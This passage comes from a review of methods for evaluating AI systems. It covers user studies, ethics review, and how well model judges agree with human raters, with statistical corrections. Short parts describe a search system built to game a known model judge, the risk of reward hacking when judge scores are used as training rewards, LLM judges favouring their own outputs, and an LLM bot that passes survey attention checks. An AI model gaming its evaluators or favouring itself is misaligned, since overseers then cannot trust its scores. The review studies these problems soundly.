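A 20-week study is short by academic standards, but AI companies can release several models in that time. Vaccaro and colleagues write that leading models advance from week to week, while large studies of dangerous capabilities can take months to plan, run and analyse. They don't measure this delay, but the dates in published work show how it arises.

The shopping study appeared in 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. The gap was partly deliberate, because the test tasks became public in June 2024 and the team wanted a model that could not have seen them in training. The team also considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its developer had retired it in October 2025. Researchers who need an older model for a fair comparison may therefore no longer be able to get it.

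Publication adds further delay. Van der Maden and colleagues finished their interviews in May 2025 and presented the results at a conference in April 2026. Only three of their 19 interviewees were using model judges, and that figure may have been out of date by the time the paper appeared.

Models can also change during a study. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through, early and late participants use different systems under the same name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using the same model version throughout for this reason. It also describes interviews by Paskov and colleagues (2026) with 16 people who had run trials of how much AI helps people with a task. The interviewees reported that rapidly changing models and shifts in users' starting points made the usual assumptions of such trials harder to meet.

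A success rate for GPT-4o is weak evidence of how a model released two years later would perform. A finding about people, such as their tendency to leave important symptoms out of a question, may stay relevant longer, though someone would have to check it with the new model.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to run fewer repeat studies. Researchers would collect past trials, fit a regression that uses a model's scores on static benchmarks to predict the measured benefit to users, and apply it to each new model. They would then run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeds a set limit. But the method needs enough comparable trials to fit the regression, and it assumes that the relationship between benchmark scores and benefit to users stays the same as models change.

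### METR's redesign: when nobody wants to be in the control group

An experiment on whether AI helps people needs some of them to work without it. In METR's first experiment with programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), participants listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Because the tasks were real work on the programmers' own projects, the experiment was much closer to actual use than a laboratory exercise.

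METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers were used to AI agents that write and test code by themselves. METR (2026) reports that more of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but would take him 20 hours.

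For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them would take nine hours each and four would take two hours each, saving 38 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the six tasks on which AI makes little difference, the experiment will record a saving of 10% instead of 38%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the missing tasks are not in the experiment.

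METR concluded that its data gave an unreliable signal and that its estimate was probably too low. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed to the refusals, although METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI. METR considered other problems less serious. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. People who worked on something else while an agent ran also struggled to say how long a task had taken.

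METR is now considering several replacements, each with a drawback. Short, intensive experiments with higher pay could improve compliance but would cover less ordinary work. Fixed tasks would prevent participants from choosing what to submit but would be less realistic. Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would prevent participants from holding back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and differences would be harder to detect. Questionnaires and records of everyday use need no control group, but they make it harder to tell what AI caused.

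METR's account is some of the best evidence about obstacles to user studies, because it describes an experiment that ran into difficulties and includes survey figures on the causes. Participants' refusal to work without AI will probably also become a problem in studies of other work where people come to depend on it. The problem is still minor for the discharge chatbot, since few patients would refuse to read a letter without help.

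### Participants who answer with a language model

People in control groups can also use AI without telling the researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, and that search engines now include AI-written answers. In the discharge study, a volunteer who was supposed to read the letter alone could paste it into another chatbot. The control group would then do better than it would have without AI, and the study would understate the chatbot's benefit.

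Online recruitment also carries the risk that a program is answering instead of a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that used a language model to complete surveys as an invented person. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), he reports that it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated answers. Each completed survey cost about five cents, far less than participants are typically paid. His experiment shows that such fraud is possible and profitable, but does not measure how common it is.

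Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and language models are good at summarising, so the rate for other tasks may be quite different.

Even modest contamination can distort a study's results and increase the number of participants it needs. Suppose that 20% of the participants in both groups of the discharge study are programs that answer equally well with or without the chatbot. A real difference of 10 points then appears as 8, and the team needs about 600 responses per group instead of 385. The programs would also answer the dose question correctly far more often than people do, which would make the hospital's letter look clearer than it is. Part of the user study would be a test with simulated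 users, without the researchers knowing. They can reduce the risk by testing people in person or recruiting them through a clinic, but both are slower and cost more.

### Ethics review, consent and the Reddit experiment

Universities usually require a committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, to review research on people before it begins. The committee weighs the risks to participants against the value of the study and checks that participants know what they are agreeing to. Review need not be a large obstacle for low-risk work. Seshadri and her colleagues classified their shopping study as minimal risk, and participants consented by reading the instructions and choosing to continue.

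A study of real heart failure patients at home would face closer scrutiny, since a misunderstood dose could put someone in hospital. In the United Kingdom, a National Health Service research ethics committee has up to 60 days to reach a decision, not counting the time researchers take to answer its questions. The committee might want a nurse to phone every patient on the first morning. That would be sensible, but the nurse would also correct the mistakes the study is meant to count, so the researchers would have to record what each patient planned to take before the nurse gave advice. Studies of children or people in a mental health crisis raise similar difficulties. If researchers exclude these groups to get approval faster, the study has no evidence about some of the users most at risk.

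Deception is harder to resolve, because telling people about an experiment can change the behaviour under study. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on its members for months. They had used language models to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that posed as people. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers had used another model to guess the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

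The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers had not asked members for consent. They argued that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be in real discussions. The moderators replied that members had come to talk to other people and had not volunteered as subjects. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

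The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with material from the same forum without experimenting on its members. Paid evaluators compared a model's arguments with ones that people had posted. This avoids the problem of consent, but it measures whether raters find an argument persuasive, which may differ from whether it changes the mind of someone who disagrees. Researchers could instead recruit people who agree to join a discussion in which some participants may be machines, and tell them afterwards which ones were. They would behave less naturally, but they would have chosen to take part. Ethics rules therefore still allow research on persuasion, but they exclude its most realistic form, as in the Zurich case.

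### Harm to raters and tests of dangerous capabilities

Research ethics also gives the strongest reason for using models in place of people, since a model judge can rate toxic material without distress. Ziems and colleagues describe safety and moderation workers whose jobs often involve sustained exposure to toxic or disturbing material, which raises serious concerns about their mental health. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had 15 people rate each of 600 sentences of varying toxicity, which required 9,000 readings.

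This argument is convincing for raters, at least once researchers have enough human ratings to check the judge against. It is weaker for users. A simulated patient cannot be harmed by a wrong dose, so it cannot show whether a real patient would be. If developers skip the user study to protect participants, the first people exposed to the risk are customers, who have not agreed to an experiment and have no nurse phoning them. A small study with consent and supervision can therefore be safer.

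Ethical limits on user studies are clearest in tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer may want to know whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, but nobody can ethically ask volunteers to try. Researchers have to use harmless proxy tasks that need similar skills, such as standard laboratory procedures. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first testing whether performance on a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than a quarter of the variation. A proxy that met this standard could still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, and researchers still wouldn't have tested whether it predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

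They also want these studies to be large enough to support a claim of safety. They divide the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, and give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. If 5% of people succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 25% with 95% power takes about 76 people per group. Detecting a doubling, to 10%, would take about 715. Each participant would need laboratory space and supervision for what might be days.

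*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about sample size. After piloting their procedure with volunteers, the researchers decided that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests did not make sense for such studies. They recommend describing in detail how AI changes the way people work because, they argue, regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

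A small descriptive study can show where novices get stuck and whether the AI gets them past that point, which a success rate alone wouldn't show. But it can't support a claim that a model is safe. If ten people try a task with AI and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A company that intends to release a model based on such a result needs a larger study.

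### Incentives and secrecy

Some researchers could run user studies but have little reason to. Bo and her colleagues found that technical researchers valued research with people less than researchers in other disciplines did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. These technical researchers may skip user studies because they prefer other methods, and more money would not necessarily change that.

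Evidence about peer review is mostly anecdotal. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that the usual automatic metrics meant little but used them because they made it easier to publish papers and win grants. Reiter has long experience in the field, but one conversation cannot show how reviewers generally behave. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) quotes researchers who said that pilot studies (small trial runs) are left out of papers because of page limits and unimpressed reviewers. Very few respondents addressed this point, and the paper is about the reporting of pilot studies, so it offers only indirect support.

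In a survey of 61 practitioners by Zhou and colleagues, which van der Maden and colleagues summarise, 77% said that they evaluated text generation mainly to report results in academic papers, not to guide decisions about release. Most of the sample were academics, and the survey predates the spread of chatbots. For people who evaluate mainly to publish, a user study is worth the extra months only if reviewers reward it. Pičulin and colleagues ask the AI community to value good user studies more highly, which implies that they think it undervalues them now. Comparing acceptance rates for similar papers with and without user studies would test more directly whether reviewers reward them.

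Companies have different incentives. A designer of in-car voice systems told van der Maden and his colleagues that projects compete for internal funding, and that early on, user-centred evaluations matter only so far as they help a project win it. Another interviewee said that when problems emerge late, the team releases the product anyway and promises to deal with them afterwards.

Outsiders seldom see the user studies that companies do run. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) interviewed 12 people who measure how language models portray social groups. Many others declined because of confidentiality agreements, and some of the 12 refused to answer certain questions for the same reason. Secrecy makes user studies look rarer than they are, by an unknown amount, and prevents other researchers from checking or learning from them.

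### Medical devices: where regulators expect user testing

Makers of medical devices face many of the same costs, but they routinely test with users because regulators expect it. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration says that when mistakes in using a device could cause serious harm, the manufacturer should identify the critical tasks and watch representative users perform them under realistic conditions. The agency recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as patients and nurses. Afterwards, the manufacturer should ask participants about any errors to find out what in the design led to them.

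The maker's stated purpose for the discharge chatbot would largely determine whether it counts as a medical device. Software sold to tell patients which dose to take might well qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot asked the same question usually would not. Two patients could therefore get the same advice from two products, only one of which had to be tested with users.

When a regulator requires user studies, it changes companies' incentives. A company that voluntarily spends five months on a user study may fall behind a competitor that does not. If every company must run one, the delay gives nobody an advantage, though it still raises costs and can keep useful products from patients for longer.

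The test uses 15 people, far fewer than the 385 per group in the earlier calculation, because it is meant to find serious mistakes and their causes, not to estimate how much better one product is than another. If one patient in five would follow the old "one a day" label, a test with 15 patients has a 96% chance of revealing the mistake at least once. If only one in 50 would, the chance falls to 26%, and the developer would need about 150 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it.

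## Agreement experiments: do model judges match human raters?

Most chatbot developers face no rule like the one for medical devices, and a model judge can rate an output in seconds. Whether it can replace a human rater depends on how often the two agree and what goes wrong when they disagree. Researchers test this by having people and models rate the same outputs.

### How a model judge works

To run a model judge on the discharge chatbot, a developer writes a prompt containing the hospital's letter, the chatbot's explanation and a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of each score. An explanation might score 5 if it states every change of medicine correctly and 1 if it contains a wrong dose. The developer also specifies a fixed format for the verdict, such as a single number, so that a program can read it. The developer then sends the judge one prompt for each explanation and averages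 the scores.

A judge can also compare two explanations and pick the better one, or sometimes call a tie. This shows which of two chatbots is better, but not whether either is good enough for patients. Because the order of the explanations can affect the choice, careful developers run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same explanation wins both times.

The task is easier when the prompt includes a checked reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare answers with references and give 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact one. A second prompt presented the two texts in the opposite order. The final score was the average of the two scores divided by 4, so an answer that scored 4 and then 2 received 0.75. For the discharge chatbot, a pharmacist could write reference explanations for 50 letters, but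 nobody could write one for every question a patient might ask.

These choices can change the result. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 120 combinations of model, prompt and rating scale on each of two tasks, rating how toxic a sentence is and how positive or negative it sounds. Changing only the scale moved the average toxicity rating by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Most of this came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". The ranking of the ten models also depended on the set-up. GLM-5.3, for example, matched people's toxicity ratings best in four set-ups and came ninth out of ten in two others. Two papers that each report using "a model judge" may therefore have used judges that behave quite differently. Averaging the ratings of three judges built on different models reduced the average deviation from human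 ratings by more than a third.

### Why raw agreement flatters

Model judges became popular partly because of an early result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of comparisons, while the raters agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, these figures fell to 66% and 63%. Many later papers summarised the result as agreement of about 80%, or human level.

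Leaving out ties can make raw agreement look better than it should, and so can counting the many cases where two raters agree by luck. Suppose a pharmacist and a model judge each accept or reject the same 100 explanations from the discharge chatbot.

| | Pharmacist accepts | Pharmacist rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

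They agree on 68 + 18 = 86 explanations. But a judge that accepted 80 explanations at random, without reading any, would on average accept 80% of the 70 that the pharmacist accepted, which is 56, and reject 20% of the 30 that she rejected, which is 6. It would agree with her on 62. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the real judge covers:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63

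A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the pharmacist 70% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa doesn't distinguish between accepting bad explanations and rejecting good ones. The judge accepted 12 of the 30 explanations the pharmacist rejected (40%), but rejected only 2 of the 70 good ones. For a chatbot that explains doses, accepting a bad explanation is the worse error, so the developer should report the two error rates separately.

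Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are bad. Suppose the chatbot improves until the pharmacist rejects only 5 explanations in 100, while the judge still misses 40% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects the same small share of the good ones. Raw agreement rises to 95%, but kappa falls to 0.54, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A difference in kappa between two studies may therefore only reflect the share of bad outputs in each.

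### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In the largest recent comparison, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgements on three sets of questions with known labels. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human raters in 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. For every model, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points below raw agreement.

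The paper attributes the gap between its raw agreement of 85% and its kappa of about 0.48 to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. If "first answer", "second answer" and "tie" are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.78. The likely main reason for the gap is that the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, which inflates it, while the kappa seems to include them. The original MT-Bench figures fit this explanation, because agreement of 66% with ties included corresponds to a kappa of 0.49.

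JudgeBench, another of the three sets, has labels that record which answer is objectively correct in subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed with 67% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.31 because guessing would get about half of them right. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, agreed with 96% and had a kappa of 0.88. On MT-Bench, the two models were almost level, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.49. Newer models have therefore become much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, while their agreement with people's preferences has hardly changed. Part of the reason is probably that people often disagree with each other about which answer is better.

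A model that judges well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, the largest change in Norman and colleagues' results table, although their abstract gives the largest change as 14 places. Ranks on MT-Bench shift easily because the scores are close together, but Llama's kappa also fell from 0.47 to 0.28. It predicted which answer people would prefer about as well as the leading models did, but often failed to identify the correct answer. A developer who wants to catch errors such as wrong doses should not choose a judge by its MT-Bench score.

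The experiment may understate what some of these models can do, because the researchers turned off or limited those models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fair.

### Order, length, self-preference and leniency

Overall agreement does not show whether a judge's errors are biased in one direction. Random errors tend to cancel out when a developer averages thousands of verdicts, but a consistent bias remains.

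Position bias is a preference for the first or second answer regardless of its content. To measure it, Norman and colleagues presented each MT-Bench pair in both orders and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, and 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.2 points for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen was also the most repeatable judge in the experiment, with a test-retest reliability of 0.99, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have thought it the best. Its verdicts barely changed when the test was repeated because it favoured the same position each time.

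A judge with low position bias can still be affected by order. MiniMax M2.7 was only 2 points from an even split because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 18% of pairs. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, as its repeated verdicts also varied more than any other judge's. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on fewer than 4% of pairs. Earlier studies had reported rates of 25% to 50%, so the best current judges have largely overcome this problem. Running both orders shows whether a particular judge still has it.

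Judges can also prefer longer answers. To test this in 2023, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list, reworded the list without adding information, and put the reworded copy at the top of the answer. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). This is encouraging but harder to interpret than the padding experiment, because a longer answer may really be better. They also used only one prompt, and warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared.

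Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or a related model. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models scoring summaries of news articles tended to score their own higher than those of others. They then trained models to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it favoured them. This makes it less likely that the models preferred their own summaries only because these were better.

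More recent evidence is weaker. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten models to mark answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to very difficult exam questions. When Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from the same company, made a mistake, it almost always accepted a wrong answer rather than rejecting a correct one. They suggest this may be related to self-preference. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote every answer, so a judge that was lenient towards every model's answers would have produced the same result. To separate self-preference from general leniency, an experimenter would also have to give Gemini 3.7 Flash wrong answers from other companies' models.

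In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made these ratings. If Claude models tend to overrate Claude's contribution, the 26% figure would be too high, though the rise could still be real if the bias stayed constant. The most direct check would be for people who know the projects to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

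A system can also score well by copying its judge. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 search competition in which two researchers, Clarke and Dietz, knew which model judge would be used. They submitted a system that reordered its search results according to that judge's output, and it scored well. Developers who use a judge's score as a training reward run a similar risk.

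Leniency is the bias that matters most for the discharge chatbot. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a 2025 experiment at the National University of Singapore with 366 faulty programs of the kind high-school students write. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the faults, and each model then judged whether the feedback from all fourteen was valid. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. If 90% of the feedback were valid, such a judge would be right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything.

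Taking a majority vote among the fourteen judges reduced the largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the judges made the same mistake. Treating feedback as invalid whenever at least four of the fourteen rejected it reduced the error to 2.8%. Developers can also use a small set of human labels to correct a judge's errors statistically.

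Leniency appears to be much less of a problem when the judge has a reference answer. The judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment saw the verified answer to each exam question and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Longer instructions also made them stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81% of their mistakes were wrong answers they had accepted, compared with 52% with the longest, though accuracy hardly changed.

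The 96.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the judges' own verdicts were used to set most of the correct labels. When at least 90% of the 60 set-ups agreed about an answer, the majority verdict became the official label, so a mistake that nearly all the judges made would count as correct. This rule settled 553 of the 600 answers. People labelled only the other 47, and on these, two set-ups that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

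### Specialist work

The raters in most agreement experiments are educated people without training in the subject. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, instead recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. For 25 questions in each field, the experts and model judges picked the better of two answers. The judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.36 and 0.28. The models are now two years old, and the improvement on JudgeBench suggests that newer ones might do better where the answers differ in accuracy. That improvement is weaker evidence about matters such as empathy, which the psychologists also had to judge.

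An agreement rate of 68% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two experts agree with each other. OpenAI measured both kinds of agreement for GDPval, a 2025 test made from real tasks in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared work by AI models with work by people in their own field, without knowing which was which, and OpenAI built an automated grader to predict their choices. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Although the gap was only 5 points, OpenAI did not consider the grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

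Even if the two figures had been equal, the grader might not have been as useful as an expert, because agreement rates don't distinguish differences in individual preference from consistent errors. Two lawyers may disagree about a contract because one cares more about brevity, and with enough lawyers such differences average out. But if the grader consistently overlooks a missing clause, running it a hundred times won't correct the error.

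Software has had automatic judges for much longer than other fields, because programmers write tests that a change to the code either passes or fails. SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to score AI agents on problems from real open-source projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which maintainers of these projects reviewed changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the study covered four maintainers, three projects and 296 changes.

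This result does not show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had no chance to respond to comments and try again, as a human programmer normally would. METR therefore presents it as a warning against reading a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness. Maintainers also care about things that tests do not cover, such as whether other people can understand the code a year later.

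Tests can also reject correct solutions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* pointed out that this can happen because programmers often write tests to check one particular change. For example, a test might expect an error message with exact wording that the problem description never mentioned. Test results are therefore imperfect evidence of an individual change's quality, whether it passes or fails.

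### How good is the human standard?

So far, disagreements between a model judge and a human rater have counted against the judge. This assumes the rater is right, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The first problem is that people disagree with each other, especially on subjective questions. The human raters in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study agreed well on whether a sentence was positive or negative (0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for many raters), but less well on toxicity (0.68). The model judges were also further from the human average on toxicity than on sentiment. If a sentence offends half of the raters, no single score is correct, and a judge that disagrees with the average may still agree with half of the raters.

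Clear tasks and trained raters reduce the problem. Han and colleagues had three people rate each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, after the raters had passed a trial with an accuracy threshold of 80%. The raters' average kappa with each other was 0.80. Of 54 model judges, 27 agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and some of these were fairly small models. It seems that a model judge can match a trained rater when the task is to compare an answer with a reference. The claim that became popular after MT-Bench was much broader.

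Researchers also ask model judges different questions from the ones human raters answered. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how later papers used SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers asked model judges to score one summary alone or to choose between two, and used scales up to 3, 10 or 100. One paper gave its own definition of fluency and another gave none. When a model judge disagrees with the human ratings, the change in the question may be the reason.

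Human evaluations are also difficult to repeat. Belz, Thomson and colleagues looked for published evaluations that other laboratories could run again, and reported in 2023 that only 13% of papers were suitable and provided enough information. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws. Laboratories that repeat an evaluation can get conflicting results, and it may be impossible to tell which result is right.

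In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried using model judges to settle conflicts between repetitions of the same human evaluation. They took three published evaluations, which covered fact-checking explanations, meeting summaries and basketball reports. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation, with one repetition matching the original and the other contradicting it. They gave the original instructions to twelve groups of language models. Every group's judgements agreed with the original and the repetition that matched it, though less clearly for the grammar of the basketball reports.

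In some cases, the model ratings may have revealed a simple mistake. One team's results for the basketball reports were nearly the reverse of the original, with the worst system ranked first. Huidrom and Belz suspect that a programming error reversed the scores. For the meeting summaries, the contradictory repetition barely correlated with any other set of ratings, which could happen if the scores were matched to the wrong summaries. Neither explanation has been confirmed.

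The evidence is weaker than the reported correlations suggest, because each correlation is based on only a few systems. For the meeting summaries, the correlations between the models' scores and the original human scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. These cover six systems and a set of human-written summaries, and both the models and the original raters scored the human-written summaries far above the rest. Without that set, the correlations calculated from the published averages fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6. The models still agreed with the original scores, but mainly because they could tell human summaries from machine ones. They were much less reliable at ranking the six systems against each other, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

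The three cases support using model judges as a cheap check on human ratings. If several different models all contradict a human evaluation, researchers should check the data for errors. The models might still be wrong, since they learn from similar text and can make the same mistake, as the lenient judges in Singapore did.

### What agreement cannot show

Thomas and colleagues argue that disagreement alone never shows which side is wrong. Their best available standard is the judgement of someone who knows the subject and had the need the system was supposed to meet. Paid raters and model judges both fall short of that standard because they are guessing what somebody else would find useful. Agreement with a person who had the need is therefore evidence that a model judge is valid, whereas a judge that agrees only with a paid rater may share the rater's wrong idea of what users want.

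This has happened in research on web search. Links between pages are extremely useful for improving search results, but several teams concluded otherwise in the early years of a long-running series of search evaluations. Their tests suggested that links did not help and might even make results worse. They were wrong because the evaluations' tasks and definition of a relevant page did not resemble the way people used the web. More careful raters, or closer agreement between them, would not have corrected the mistake. Similarly, perfect agreement between the pharmacist and the model judge would not reveal the dosing error that the old box in the patient's cupboard can cause.

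## Statistical theory: combining a few human ratings with many model ratings

A developer who can't replace the pharmacist with a model judge can still use both. The pharmacist rates a few hundred explanations, the judge rates thousands, and a statistical correction removes the judge's average error from the result. This works even with a mediocre judge, because the pharmacist's ratings show how far off the judge is. Survey statisticians call the basic method the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes it for scientists who have many machine predictions, such as predicted protein structures, and few laboratory measurements.

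### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the discharge chatbot has written 10,200 explanations. The pharmacist rates 200 of them, picked at random, and the judge rates all 10,200. Their ratings fall in the same proportions as in the earlier table of 100 explanations, where the pharmacist accepted 70% and the judge accepted 80%.

On the 10,000 explanations that only the judge rated, its average has a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) of just 0.4 percentage points. A developer who used the judge alone would therefore report 80% with great confidence and be wrong by 10 points. More judge ratings would reduce the standard error but would not correct the 10-point error.

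*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula behind this error. If θ is the true share of acceptable explanations, then

judge's acceptance rate = θ × (share of good explanations it accepts) + (1 − θ) × (share of bad explanations it accepts)

The judge accepts 68 of every 70 good explanations and 12 of every 30 bad ones, so it accepts 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.80 of all explanations. The error depends on θ. With the same acceptance rates for good and bad explanations, the judge would report 69% for a chatbot whose true share is 50%, and 91% for one whose true share is 90%. An improvement of 40 points would look like one of 23. A developer therefore can't measure the judge's error on one chatbot and subtract it from another's score.

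Prediction-powered inference estimates the error afresh each time. Write f for the judge's rating of an explanation and Y for the pharmacist's, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. With N explanations that only the judge has rated and n that both have rated,

corrected estimate = average of f over the N − average of (f − Y) over the n

Among the 200 shared explanations, the judge wrongly accepts 24 and wrongly rejects 4, so its average is too high by 20/200, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

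The pharmacist's 200 ratings would have given 70% by themselves. The benefit of the judge is a smaller standard error, which is the square root of the variance:

variance = (variance of f − Y) / n + (variance of f) / N

The second term is tiny because N is 10,000. The first depends on how much the judge's errors vary from one explanation to the next, and they vary less than the pharmacist's ratings do. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.13/200 + 0.16/10,000, compared with 0.21/200 for the pharmacist's ratings alone. The standard error falls from 3.2 points to about 2.6. Without the judge, the pharmacist would need about 315 ratings to reach the same standard error, or 115 more than the 200 used here.

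A very poor judge can make this estimate worse. If the judge tossed a coin for each explanation, the standard error would rise to 4.8 points, well above what the pharmacist achieves alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, calculated from the data. A useless judge gets a weight near 0. In the example, the best weight is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, about what 345 human ratings alone would give.

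Another approach adjusts the pass mark instead of the judge's average. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-rated set to estimate how often the judge flags bad outputs and how often it flags good ones. It then uses these rates to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the failure rate the judge reports. If a hospital tolerates 10% unacceptable explanations, this lenient judge should flag no more than about 8.6%. The estimates are uncertain because the human-rated set is small. Only 60 of the 200 explanations are bad, so the estimate that the judge catches 60% of them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

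### Spending human ratings where the judge is least predictable

Researchers often have people rate a sample, report that an LLM judge agrees with them well enough, and then use the judge's ratings alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human ratings, although they are the quantity of interest. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which the judge rates every output and people then rate a subsample. The researcher sets each output's probability of selection in advance.

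The analysis first predicts each output's human rating from the judge's rating. If a person has also rated the output, the analysis adds the actual rating minus the predicted one, divided by the output's probability of being selected for human rating. An output with a one in ten chance of selection therefore represents ten similar outputs. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains valid if either the prediction model or the selection probabilities are correct. The selection probabilities are correct here because the researcher set them.

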